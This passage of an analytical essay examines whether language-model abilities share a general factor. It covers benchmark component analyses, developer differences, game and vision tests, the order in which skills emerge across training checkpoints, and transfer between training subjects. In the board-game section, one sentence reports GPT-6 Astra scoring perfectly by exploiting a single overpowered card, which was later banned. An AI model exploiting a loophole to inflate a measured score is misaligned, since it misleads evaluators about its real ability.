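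The earlier decline rests on slightly more data. On all five tests, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each group. Krakauer argues that the models within a group were released too close together for a time trend to matter, so the decline must reflect real differences between them. But a correlation of 0.73 based on seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.96. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the top of a test, more of the remaining difference between models is due to chance, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised.

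If models had specialised, we might expect a second factor alongside the general one. Krakauer looked for one in seven analyses, using parallel analysis (the comparison with random numbers), and never confirmed it. This is weak evidence for a single ability, because in six of the seven analyses a second factor could not have passed. In the analysis of five tests and 19 models, for example, the total variance is 5 and the first component takes 4.5 of it. That left only 0.5 for a second component, which needed more than 1.48 to pass.

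### Why leftover scores correlate negatively

After finding the general factor in the five tests, Krakauer subtracted it from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and they averaged −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation that the general factor hides, in which "knowledge trades off against code".

The negative average would have appeared whether or not models specialise. The weights in the first component were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model scores 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations above the mean for all models on the five tests. Subtracting its average of 1.0 leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. A model's differences from its own average always add up to zero, so if it is above that average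 on some tests, it must be below it on others.

It follows that the leftovers have to correlate negatively on average. Let the leftover scores on each test have variance v, and let r be the average correlation between two tests. The sum of the five leftovers is zero for every model, so its variance is also zero. That variance is made up of 5 variances and 20 covariances (each test paired with each of the other four), so

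5v + 20rv = 0, which gives r = −1/4.

Krakauer's average of −0.24 is almost exactly this number. Five columns of random numbers would give about the same result, so the average is not evidence of specialisation.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs are positive or negative, so the pattern could still be informative. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and the science questions, 0.53 between school mathematics and programming, and −0.80 between school mathematics and the science questions. The tests of difficult reasoning seem to go together, as do the more routine ones. Krakauer adds that four of six pairs kept the same sign from one generation of models to the next, and concludes that the trade-offs are real. But all four of those pairs were negative, and with four tests the leftover correlations have to average about −1/3. Most pairs will therefore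 be negative in any group of models, so many of the signs will match anyway.

A simpler way to check for a trade-off is to remove only the time trend. When Krakauer did this, school mathematics and the science questions still correlated at 0.47, which was the lowest of the ten correlations but still positive. Models that were unusually good at one tended to be good at the other, though less reliably than for other pairs of tests. This is consistent with models having a lot of general strength while leaning towards one kind of task. It doesn't suggest that getting better at one makes a model worse at the other.

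### Differences between developers

Epoch's own component analysis gives a different kind of evidence for the contingent world. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. That is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, with video games and computer-aided design as well as mathematics and programming.

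The second component was weaker and only borderline significant. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
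| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Models with a high score on this component are better at agent tasks than their general strength would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and without a similar effort in mathematics, its models weren't exceptional at it. In the deep world, a developer couldn't produce models with such uneven strengths.

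Epoch regards this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, with good reason. The first component's weights are all positive, and the two sets of weights must be orthogonal, so some of the second component's weights had to be negative. The contrast between agent tasks and mathematics therefore isn't surprising in itself. The grouping of models by company is more surprising, but five versions of Claude are not five independent observations, since a company reuses much of its data and methods. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

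Later measurements strengthen the evidence that developers differ. Epoch now calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models have been better at software than their general scores imply. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both came within a point of their general scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

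These differences are small compared with the pace of progress. Astra's two subject scores are six points apart, which is about five months of improvement at 14 points a year, if a point means the same on both indices. That gap might matter to somebody choosing a programming assistant, but a strategy of keeping AI narrow needs a much wider one. Neither company was trying to make its model bad at anything, though, so these gaps come from differences in emphasis alone. A developer who tried to separate the abilities might produce larger gaps.

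A high score on the general index also doesn't guarantee good results in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Learning from practice

Epoch suggests testing the general factor with a new benchmark for an ability that developers haven't worked on. If strong models do well anyway, that would favour the deep world. In the contingent world, they should have little advantage. The test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get the most attention, which may mislead people about how uneven models are.

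Epoch's board-game benchmark comes close to such a test. In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part that Epoch uses. Epoch chose the game because it is fairly obscure and depends mostly on cards, so that memory of the game and poor vision would not decide the result. Models played it repeatedly and could take notes between attempts. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no progress over up to 30 attempts. All three stayed far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives.

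The models handled even basic tactics badly. Careless play causes "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards and ends the day sooner. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and random play took 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1. Detailed advice from an experienced player helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Newer models started from a higher level than models from a year earlier but were no better at learning. Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training covered.

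That conclusion held for only a few months. Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. GPT-6 Astra at first got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card, as the best human player had, and Epoch has since banned it. Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

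Some of the apparent change may come from the test itself. Outside auditors told Epoch that its set-up made learning harder than necessary. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and software summarises the rest. In one comparison, summarising sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. The July results may therefore have understated what models could do.

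Other game results have changed just as fast. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely win this card game a few months earlier, but now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model works out an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution.

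This is what we would expect if a general ability were growing and the games were simply hard. But it would also happen if developers noticed the weakness, which any of them could read about in Epoch's July report, and trained models on similar games. Some of Epoch's other results are harder to explain that way. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has never named, and they rebuild large pieces of software nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones. Training on related tasks could still have helped in both cases, though it would be strange if developers had targeted an unnamed game.

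### Seeing

Vision may be a better candidate for a separate ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

That percentage is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't mean that models usually fail at vision. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. A model that got 97% right would make about 16 mistakes, and if they followed the overall pattern, about 12 would be visual. The share also depends on how many questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes it good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how common they are.

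*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by first checking, independently of how models did, that ordinary people could reliably answer its 2,876 questions, which cover seven kinds of visual task. Models still had consistent weaknesses. Epoch's second component also separated vision from other abilities, and in the small study by Haznitrama and colleagues, an image-based pattern-completion test had almost no correlation with standard benchmarks.

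Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. This is more informative than the number of mistakes because it shows what happens when a model's reasoning time changes. If one ability governed every task, and extra reasoning raised that ability, it should help with pictures too. The simplest explanation is that a model has to extract the right information from an image before it can reason about it, so reasoning for longer won't help much if the model has misread the image. Vision may therefore depend on processes that other tasks don't use, even if all the later processing is shared.

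### Uneven abilities can rise together

Weaknesses like these lead some philosophers to reject a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to weight them. An octopus, a chess program and a person are good at different things, so any ranking of the three depends on an arbitrary choice of tests.

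They see AI as a "strange intelligence" that will be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. It may also make bizarre mistakes at tasks it usually does brilliantly. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from these mistakes, since optical illusions fool people too, and that doesn't make people unintelligent. For the same reason, they argue that success at one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability.

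But abilities can be very uneven and still rise together. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 20 |
| Current | 75 | 35 |
| Next | 90 | 50 |

The correlation between two tests depends on how models compare with each other on each test, and it doesn't change if one test is uniformly harder. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on counting than on mathematics, the two scores would still correlate perfectly. The strange profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, and even with the deep world, because one shared ability could produce very different scores if some tasks demanded much more of it.

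They say their argument that a single scale loses a lot of information depends on different abilities being only weakly correlated. Abilities are weakly correlated across chess programs, octopuses and people, but much less so across language models built in the usual way, where a few scores predict the others fairly well. Their warning about judging a system by one kind of task is therefore too strong for ordinary language models, though it would be sound for a deliberately narrow one.

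A model's weakness compared with human performance may also be temporary. In the table, the current model is bad at counting objects, but the next version, built in the same way, is 15 points better. Someone who saw only the current model could mistake it for a system that will stay narrow.

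## Do abilities appear together, or one after another?

Scores from finished models don't show the order in which the models acquired their abilities. But some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint and look for the point of emergence, where accuracy first passes a chosen threshold.

In one example task, a model sees "run" and has to answer "RUNNING". The task can be split into two steps, adding "-ing" and switching to capitals. If the task reduces to those steps, they are sufficient, so a model that can do both and combine them can do the whole task. Calling the steps prerequisites means claiming that they are necessary, so that no model can do the whole task without being able to do each one. Neither claim implies the other. A model might answer "RUNNING" because that word in capitals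 was common in its training text, without having any general method of capitalising words. Or it might manage both steps separately and never combine them.

Checkpoints can test both claims because they show when each ability appears. If the steps are sufficient, the ability to do the whole task should appear soon after the last step. If the steps are necessary, it should not appear before any of them. Both claims matter for safety. A model that has all the parts of a dangerous task can already do the task, or very nearly, if those parts are sufficient. If they are necessary, a developer could prevent a model from doing the task by withholding one part.

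### A consistent order

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three were simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital or translating a word, and the other 38 were composites that chain simple tasks, as in the "RUNNING" example. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. In the main analysis, they counted a task as having emerged once accuracy passed 80%.

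Abilities emerged in a similar order in every model. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and picking facts out of a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two models from the same project, one trained mainly on natural language and the other largely on code. If emergence times roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 means that two randomly chosen tasks emerge in the same order in both models about four times in five.

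This agreement depends on using an absolute threshold. Under a relative threshold, a task emerges when the model reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task. The average correlation then falls to about 0.5, and is below 0.1 for one pair of models. Suppose a model's translation score climbs early to 30% and stays there. The model never reaches an absolute threshold of 80%, but it reaches 80% of its best score as soon as it scores 24%. Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds credit weak models with abilities they don't have.

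That is a good reason to prefer absolute thresholds, but it also changes what the 0.81 means. Liu and colleagues group all the tasks that never emerged at the end of the order. If two models fail at the same hard tasks, those tasks will therefore be placed at the end for both, even though neither model learned them. Some of the agreement thus reflects which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learn them.

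### Wholes that arrive before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases before both. If a composite and its two parts were equally hard and emerged in random order, the composite would come first a third of the time, far more often than three times in 76. But composites are usually harder, because the model has to get every step right, so they would tend to emerge later even if the model solved them without using the parts.

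Some of the 54 cases may also be uninformative. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve writing a word backwards, and Liu and colleagues mention that scores on these were usually zero throughout training. A composite that never emerges can't emerge before its prerequisites, so if the count includes such cases, they support the prerequisite claim automatically.

All three composites that beat both their parts involve giving the first letter of something, and the design of the tasks probably explains why. The example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites start from a single word, so the simple task may be harder than the step the composites need. Other composites allow shortcuts. One is to give the first letter of the Spanish for "hello", which is "hola", so a model that knows no Spanish can get it right by giving the first letter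 of the English word. Another is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, which is just the last letter of the original word. Liu and colleagues say that their prerequisites describe how they built the tasks, and that a model may not depend on the same steps.

There is much less evidence on lag. The paper doesn't report how long after learning the last part a model learns the whole task, and its checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, which would hide any short lag. The threshold would also produce a lag even if the parts were sufficient, because mistakes compound, as in the earlier example with ten calls. With two independent steps, each has to reach about 89% accuracy before the composite task reaches 80%. A better test would compare the composite's accuracy at each checkpoint with the product of the parts' accuracies. If the composite stayed well below that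 product, it would show that the model had the parts but wasn't combining them.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They predicted how accuracy on a composite would change during training using only the scores of other tasks, with more weight on tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. When the other tasks included composites, the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model. With only simple tasks, it was between 19 and 32 points, though in most models the predicted curves kept roughly the right shape. Progress on simple tasks was therefore a fair guide to when a composite would improve, but a poor guide to how accurate the model would be on it. We would expect this if combining steps takes some extra learning, although leaving out the composites also left less data to predict from.

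### Random timing

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that abilities don't arrive at predictable times, even if they arrive in a consistent order. They studied five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that had different random starting parameters. In one test, the model saw a string of digits, then the same string again without its last digit, and had to supply the missing digit.

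Copies of the same size learned to do this at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In each case the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

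Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token counts. To repeat a string, a model needs some heads that attend to the previous token and others that find what followed that token last time. The relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly just before the jump and had the right patterns just after it. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. The earlier model therefore already had nearly everything it needed, but an evaluator could not have known this from its score, which was still close to zero.

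A toy experiment helps reconcile random timing with a stable order. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models to predict 16 equally hard binary digits, each of which depended on a different set of three input digits. The models learned them abruptly, in an order that varied with the random starting parameters. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct patterns, the models learned the whole task almost at once.

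So when tasks are equally hard, the order in which they emerge is a matter of chance. Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic, so the differences in difficulty outweigh chance. If a task's place in the order is the sum of its difficulty, which is the same for every model, and an independent random amount, then a correlation of 0.81 between models means that difficulty accounts for 81% of the variance. The random spread is then about half as large as the spread in difficulty, so two tasks of similar difficulty can easily swap places. A developer who saw a harmless ability emerge before a dangerous one of similar difficulty could not count on the same order in the next model.

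The two studies also measure different things. Most of Liu and colleagues' scores average many questions, while Baherwani and colleagues mainly followed a single prompt for each task. When they tried several prompts for the same copying task, the same model learned to handle them at different times. On average, only about six of the 16 heads that mattered most for one prompt were also among the top 16 for another, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The researchers suspect that a model may learn how to copy separately from when to copy. If that is right, a model could have a general method and still fail to use it in some cases where it applies. But the models were small and the tasks elementary, and the researchers say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

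Earlier training can also change when abilities appear. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic before giving it any ordinary text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 80% sooner than a model that started with ordinary text, and finished at 87.4% compared with 77.3%. Starting with exercises in sorting and combining sets brought no such benefit, and the final average was 76.8%. Baherwani and colleagues tried similar early training with other artificial data and four random starting points. The ability to repeat a word seen earlier in the text tended to appear sooner, but the ability to continue a numbered pattern did not reliably do so.

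### Separate skills or combinations of skills

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many discrete skills, which they call quanta. In their theory, a model acquires each skill suddenly, starting with those that most improve its predictions. A few skills are useful all the time and many are useful only rarely, so thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth improvement in average performance. Baherwani and colleagues regard the sudden jumps they observed as support for this theory.

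The theory can explain why skills appear in a stable order even if they are unconnected. Two models that learn from similar text will have similar uses for each skill, so both will learn the common skills early. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, the theory usually treats skills as independent, so it doesn't predict that models will learn a composite task after its parts.

In Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's framework, a piece of text usually calls for several skills at once, so a model that gets better at predicting text must be getting better at using skills together. They conclude that competence at groups of skills improves at the same rate as competence at single skills. With 1,000 skills, there are more than eight trillion possible groups of five, far too many for a model to practise each one. A model that could handle most of them would therefore have to combine skills in ways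 that its training text never did.

These theories imply different delays between learning the parts of a composite task and learning the whole. If Arora and Goyal are right, the delay should be short. If a composite counts as one more skill in Michaud and colleagues' sense, it may arrive much later, or never, because it is rarely useful for predicting text. The failures at writing words backwards are consistent with Michaud and colleagues' theory, since hardly any text requires a translated word in reverse. But they are evidence about combining skills only if the models could already reverse words, which is difficult in itself because language models process tokens, not letters.

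### One fact, asked in six ways

The step from reducibility to joint learning is easier to study when the translation between tasks is too simple to be much of an obstacle. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) come close to this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* by asking for the same fact in different formats. Somebody who can answer the open question "What is the capital city of France?" can also pick Paris from a list or judge whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true, because they only have to compare the answer they recall with the words in the question.

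Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a fact as having emerged in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts had emerged there. If the model draws on a single store of facts, a fact that has emerged in one format should be available in every other format in which the model is competent. They counted a fact as co-emerging in a second format if it was available there by the time it had emerged in the first and the model was competent in the second.

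This happened in only 52.1% of the 1,031 cases that could test it.

| Format | Facts that co-emerged |
|---|---|
| Choose the right answer from four | 72.3% |
| Judge a statement true or false | 65.3% |
| Answer an open question | 49.7% |
| Fill in a blank | 47.4% |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | 41.9% |
| Complete a sentence | 31.9% |

A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better, at 49.7% overall. A stricter threshold for each fact raised its figure to 66.5%, but left fewer cases to test. The smaller model's figure stayed at about 50% at every threshold.

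Some of these failures are weaker evidence against a shared store than they look, because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. A model can choose Paris from a list by ruling out Hanoi and Brasília, even if it can't name France's capital unprompted. So it is no surprise that facts that had emerged in a recognition format co-emerged in the other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, leaving aside the true-or-false format. But the rates were only 40% to 90% for facts that had emerged in a format where the model has to produce the answer. Those failures are harder to reconcile with a shared store, because the model could already produce the word "Paris" and only needed to use it.

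The definition of competence is also lenient, since a format can qualify while three-quarters of the facts are still missing from it. A model that was gradually getting better at following the format would therefore produce many apparent failures, and some of the missing facts will have appeared at later checkpoints. The 52.1% figure includes only facts that appeared on time, so the share that eventually appeared may be higher.

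Even so, this result is hard to explain for anyone who argues that a model will learn two tasks together because one reduces to the other. Few reductions between useful tasks could be simpler than matching a remembered word to a list, yet facts still failed to appear on time in about half of cases. Training only rewards a model for predicting its text, and the model can do this with separate routines for questions, quizzes and ordinary sentences.

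Elhelo and colleagues found signs of separate routines inside several models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of components that mattered only to that combination. In one model, for facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Their search favored sets with this property, so the result shows that formats have some components of their own but doesn't rule out that they also share many.

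The separation was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In a test on the locations of landmarks, switching off a format's own components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more dependent on the components for other formats. Switching off those that mattered most reduced accuracy by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. Plausibly, the model carries out the reduction in writing, by recalling the fact as if answering an open question and then comparing it with the options. If so, reducibility may be a better guide to what reasoning models can do than to what a model learns during pretraining.

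### When one mastery seems to imply another

Researchers can also look for order by comparing finished models. If one skill is necessary for another, few models should have the second without the first. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns across 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They used a language model to list the skills each question requires, grouped these skills into 100 broader ones, and fitted a statistical model to estimate every language model's strength in each. They counted a model as having mastered a skill if they expected it to get more than half of that skill's questions right.

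In a mathematics example from Arda and colleagues, 55 models had mastered combinations of dice rolls, 167 had mastered divisibility rules for factorials, and 52 had mastered both. So 95% of the models that were good at dice problems were also good at divisibility, but only 31% of those good at divisibility were good at dice. Arda and colleagues draw a link from one skill to another when these two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points and the skills have an odds ratio above 10, which indicates a strong association. The odds ratio compares the odds of mastering the common skill among models that have the rarer one with the odds among models that lack it. After they removed links that duplicated a path through a third skill, 304 remained, connecting 86 of the 100 skills.

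Unequal difficulty can produce this apparent one-way mastery without any reduction. If models had a single general ability and each mastered every skill up to its own level, all the models that mastered dice would also master divisibility, the easier skill. Here is how the dice example compares with what that explanation predicts and with two unrelated skills.

| | Observed | One ability, unequal difficulty | Unrelated skills |
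|---|---|---|---|
| Models that master both | 52 | 55 | About 2 |
| Share of dice models that master divisibility | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| Share of divisibility models that master dice | 31% | 33% | 1% |

The observed numbers are very close to the middle column. The direction of the links adds no information, because the rule makes every link run from the more commonly mastered skill to the rarer one, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge. They also shuffled the results for each skill among the models 200 times and never found more than 51 links, compared with 1,031 in the real data before any removals. This is strong evidence that the skills are related, but it isn't evidence against a single general ability, because shuffling removes all relationships between skills, including any that a general ability would produce.

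Individual links are also fragile. Only 29 of them remained when the researchers moved the cut-off for mastery from 50% to 40% and 60%. When they repeated the analysis within five families of models, any two families shared between 9% and 31% of the links found in either. A link that came from a reduction between two tasks should appear in every family that can carry out the translation. Small samples could explain some of the disagreement between families.

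The single-ability explanation also has trouble, because it implies that a stronger model should be able to do everything a weaker one can. On 38% of SkillEval's held-out questions, the strongest model was wrong and at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters was right. This figure exaggerates the problem, since some of the thousands of models would be right by luck. A comparison with people is more useful. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) gave eight models school mathematics questions that students had also answered. Stronger students could generally answer the questions that weaker students could. This was significantly less true of the models, even after adjusting for the overlap expected by chance.

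Cui and colleagues also tested directly whether prerequisites are necessary, using those in New York State's mathematics curriculum. Models often answered a question correctly but failed questions on its prerequisite topics. This suggests that the order in which topics are taught need not apply to models. But a language model assigned the questions to topics, and a manual check found it was right only 79.3% of the time, so some of the apparent violations of that order must come from wrong labels.

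A researcher could test whether one skill is a prerequisite for another, or merely easier, by comparing matched pairs of skills. For example, divisibility and dice problems both involve counting and factorials. They could be compared with a pair that differs as much in difficulty but has no plausible connection, such as dice problems and an organic chemistry skill that is as common among models as divisibility. If there is only one ability, models that are good at dice should lack the chemistry skill as rarely as they lack the divisibility skill. If the mathematical skills depend on each other, models that are good at dice should lack the divisibility skill less often than the chemistry skill. The researcher should also compare models with the same overall score and count near-copies of a model only once.

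Skill estimates may currently be too coarse for this. Arda and colleagues checked how well their estimate of a skill predicted accuracy on new questions requiring it. The average correlation was 0.35 after they controlled for each model's overall accuracy, but only 0.02 after they controlled for its accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. The skill estimates therefore add almost no information to ordinary subtask scores. Arda and colleagues conclude that establishing real prerequisites would require training a model on one skill and measuring what happens to the others.

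## Does training on one task improve others?

To measure transfer from one task to another cleanly, researchers train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one on mathematics, say, and the other on different material. They then test both copies on subjects far from mathematics. Since only the training material differs, it must have caused any difference in scores too large to be chance.

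The second copy matters because almost any training can raise a score by teaching a model to answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on 500 ordinary mathematics problems. The original model scored 13%, largely because it didn't put its answers where the scoring program could read them. It scored 55% after a first stage of training, which taught it the expected form, and 65% after a second. Of the 52-point gain, only the 10 points from the second stage are good evidence of transfer.

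*GlyphBench* (2026) trained copies of one small model on games, mathematics or programming, with the same training objective and batch size for each, and tested them on separate reasoning problems. This comes close to a clean comparison of training tasks, whereas many other studies compare a trained model only with the same model before that training.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers have two main ways to train a model on mathematics after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce worked answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

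Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training the same pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on a larger model's written reasoning, keeping only the solutions that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only a correct final answer.

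| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Timing and order of events | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
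| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all eight of the other scores, while supervised fine-tuning improved two and lowered six. Existing models showed a similar split on tasks that need little reasoning. All eight models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked answers did worse than their starting models, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning, all except DAPO-Qwen-32B, did better.

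Some of these scores are poor measures of ability. The test of made-up claims has yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely answered in a form the scoring program could read. The original model also scored well below the guessing rate on the planning test, which is multiple choice. Much of the gain on that test, the largest in the table, may therefore come from learning the answer format.

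Huan and colleagues' analysis of the models' wording supports this reading. When they asked for a resignation email, the supervised model's reply contained 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model had learned to deliberate like its teacher and did so even when writing an email. The reinforcement model's reply contained 14 such tokens. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends not to change the rest of the model's behaviour.

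However, the experiment changed more than the training method. The supervised model learned from another model's writing. Its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was also fifty times higher, and the paper doesn't show that the two methods used equal computation. In *ROSS* (2026), supervised training on a model's own successful answers to mathematics problems raised its scores on all three tests of programming and instruction following. Whose answers a model learns from may therefore matter more than whether developers use imitation or reinforcement.

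### Four subjects, four tests

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 examples from one of four subjects. The logic examples were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then tested each copy on all four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Its last column is the gain from training on the tested subject minus the largest gain from training on any other subject.

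| Test | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science | Trained on logic | Trained on puzzles | Extra from own subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Science | 9.0 | 27.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Logic | 9.0 | 3.6 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 63.8 |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 22.9 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. This is probably because the model already knew a good deal of mathematics, and any of the four kinds of training taught it to write out its working and finish with a readable answer. The puzzles are unlikely to have taught it algebra. Small differences in testing also affect scores. Elsewhere in the paper, the model trained on mathematics scores 82.8% on the same test instead of 66.3%, presumably because the researchers ran the test differently.

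In the table, training on each subject gave the best result on that subject's own test, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared ability. If training could only raise or lower one ability, the subject that raised it most would give the best result on every test. But unless the gains in mathematics come entirely from formatting, they are evidence against the opposite view, that every ability needs separate work. The truth seems to lie between the deep and contingent worlds that Epoch AI describes.

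*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across six subjects in larger models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other subjects. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what code will do, and answering questions about tables only when they practised those tasks.

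Transfer between two subjects can also be mostly one-way. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics answers made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One reason may be that the training signal for programs is less reliable, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

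### When other abilities get worse

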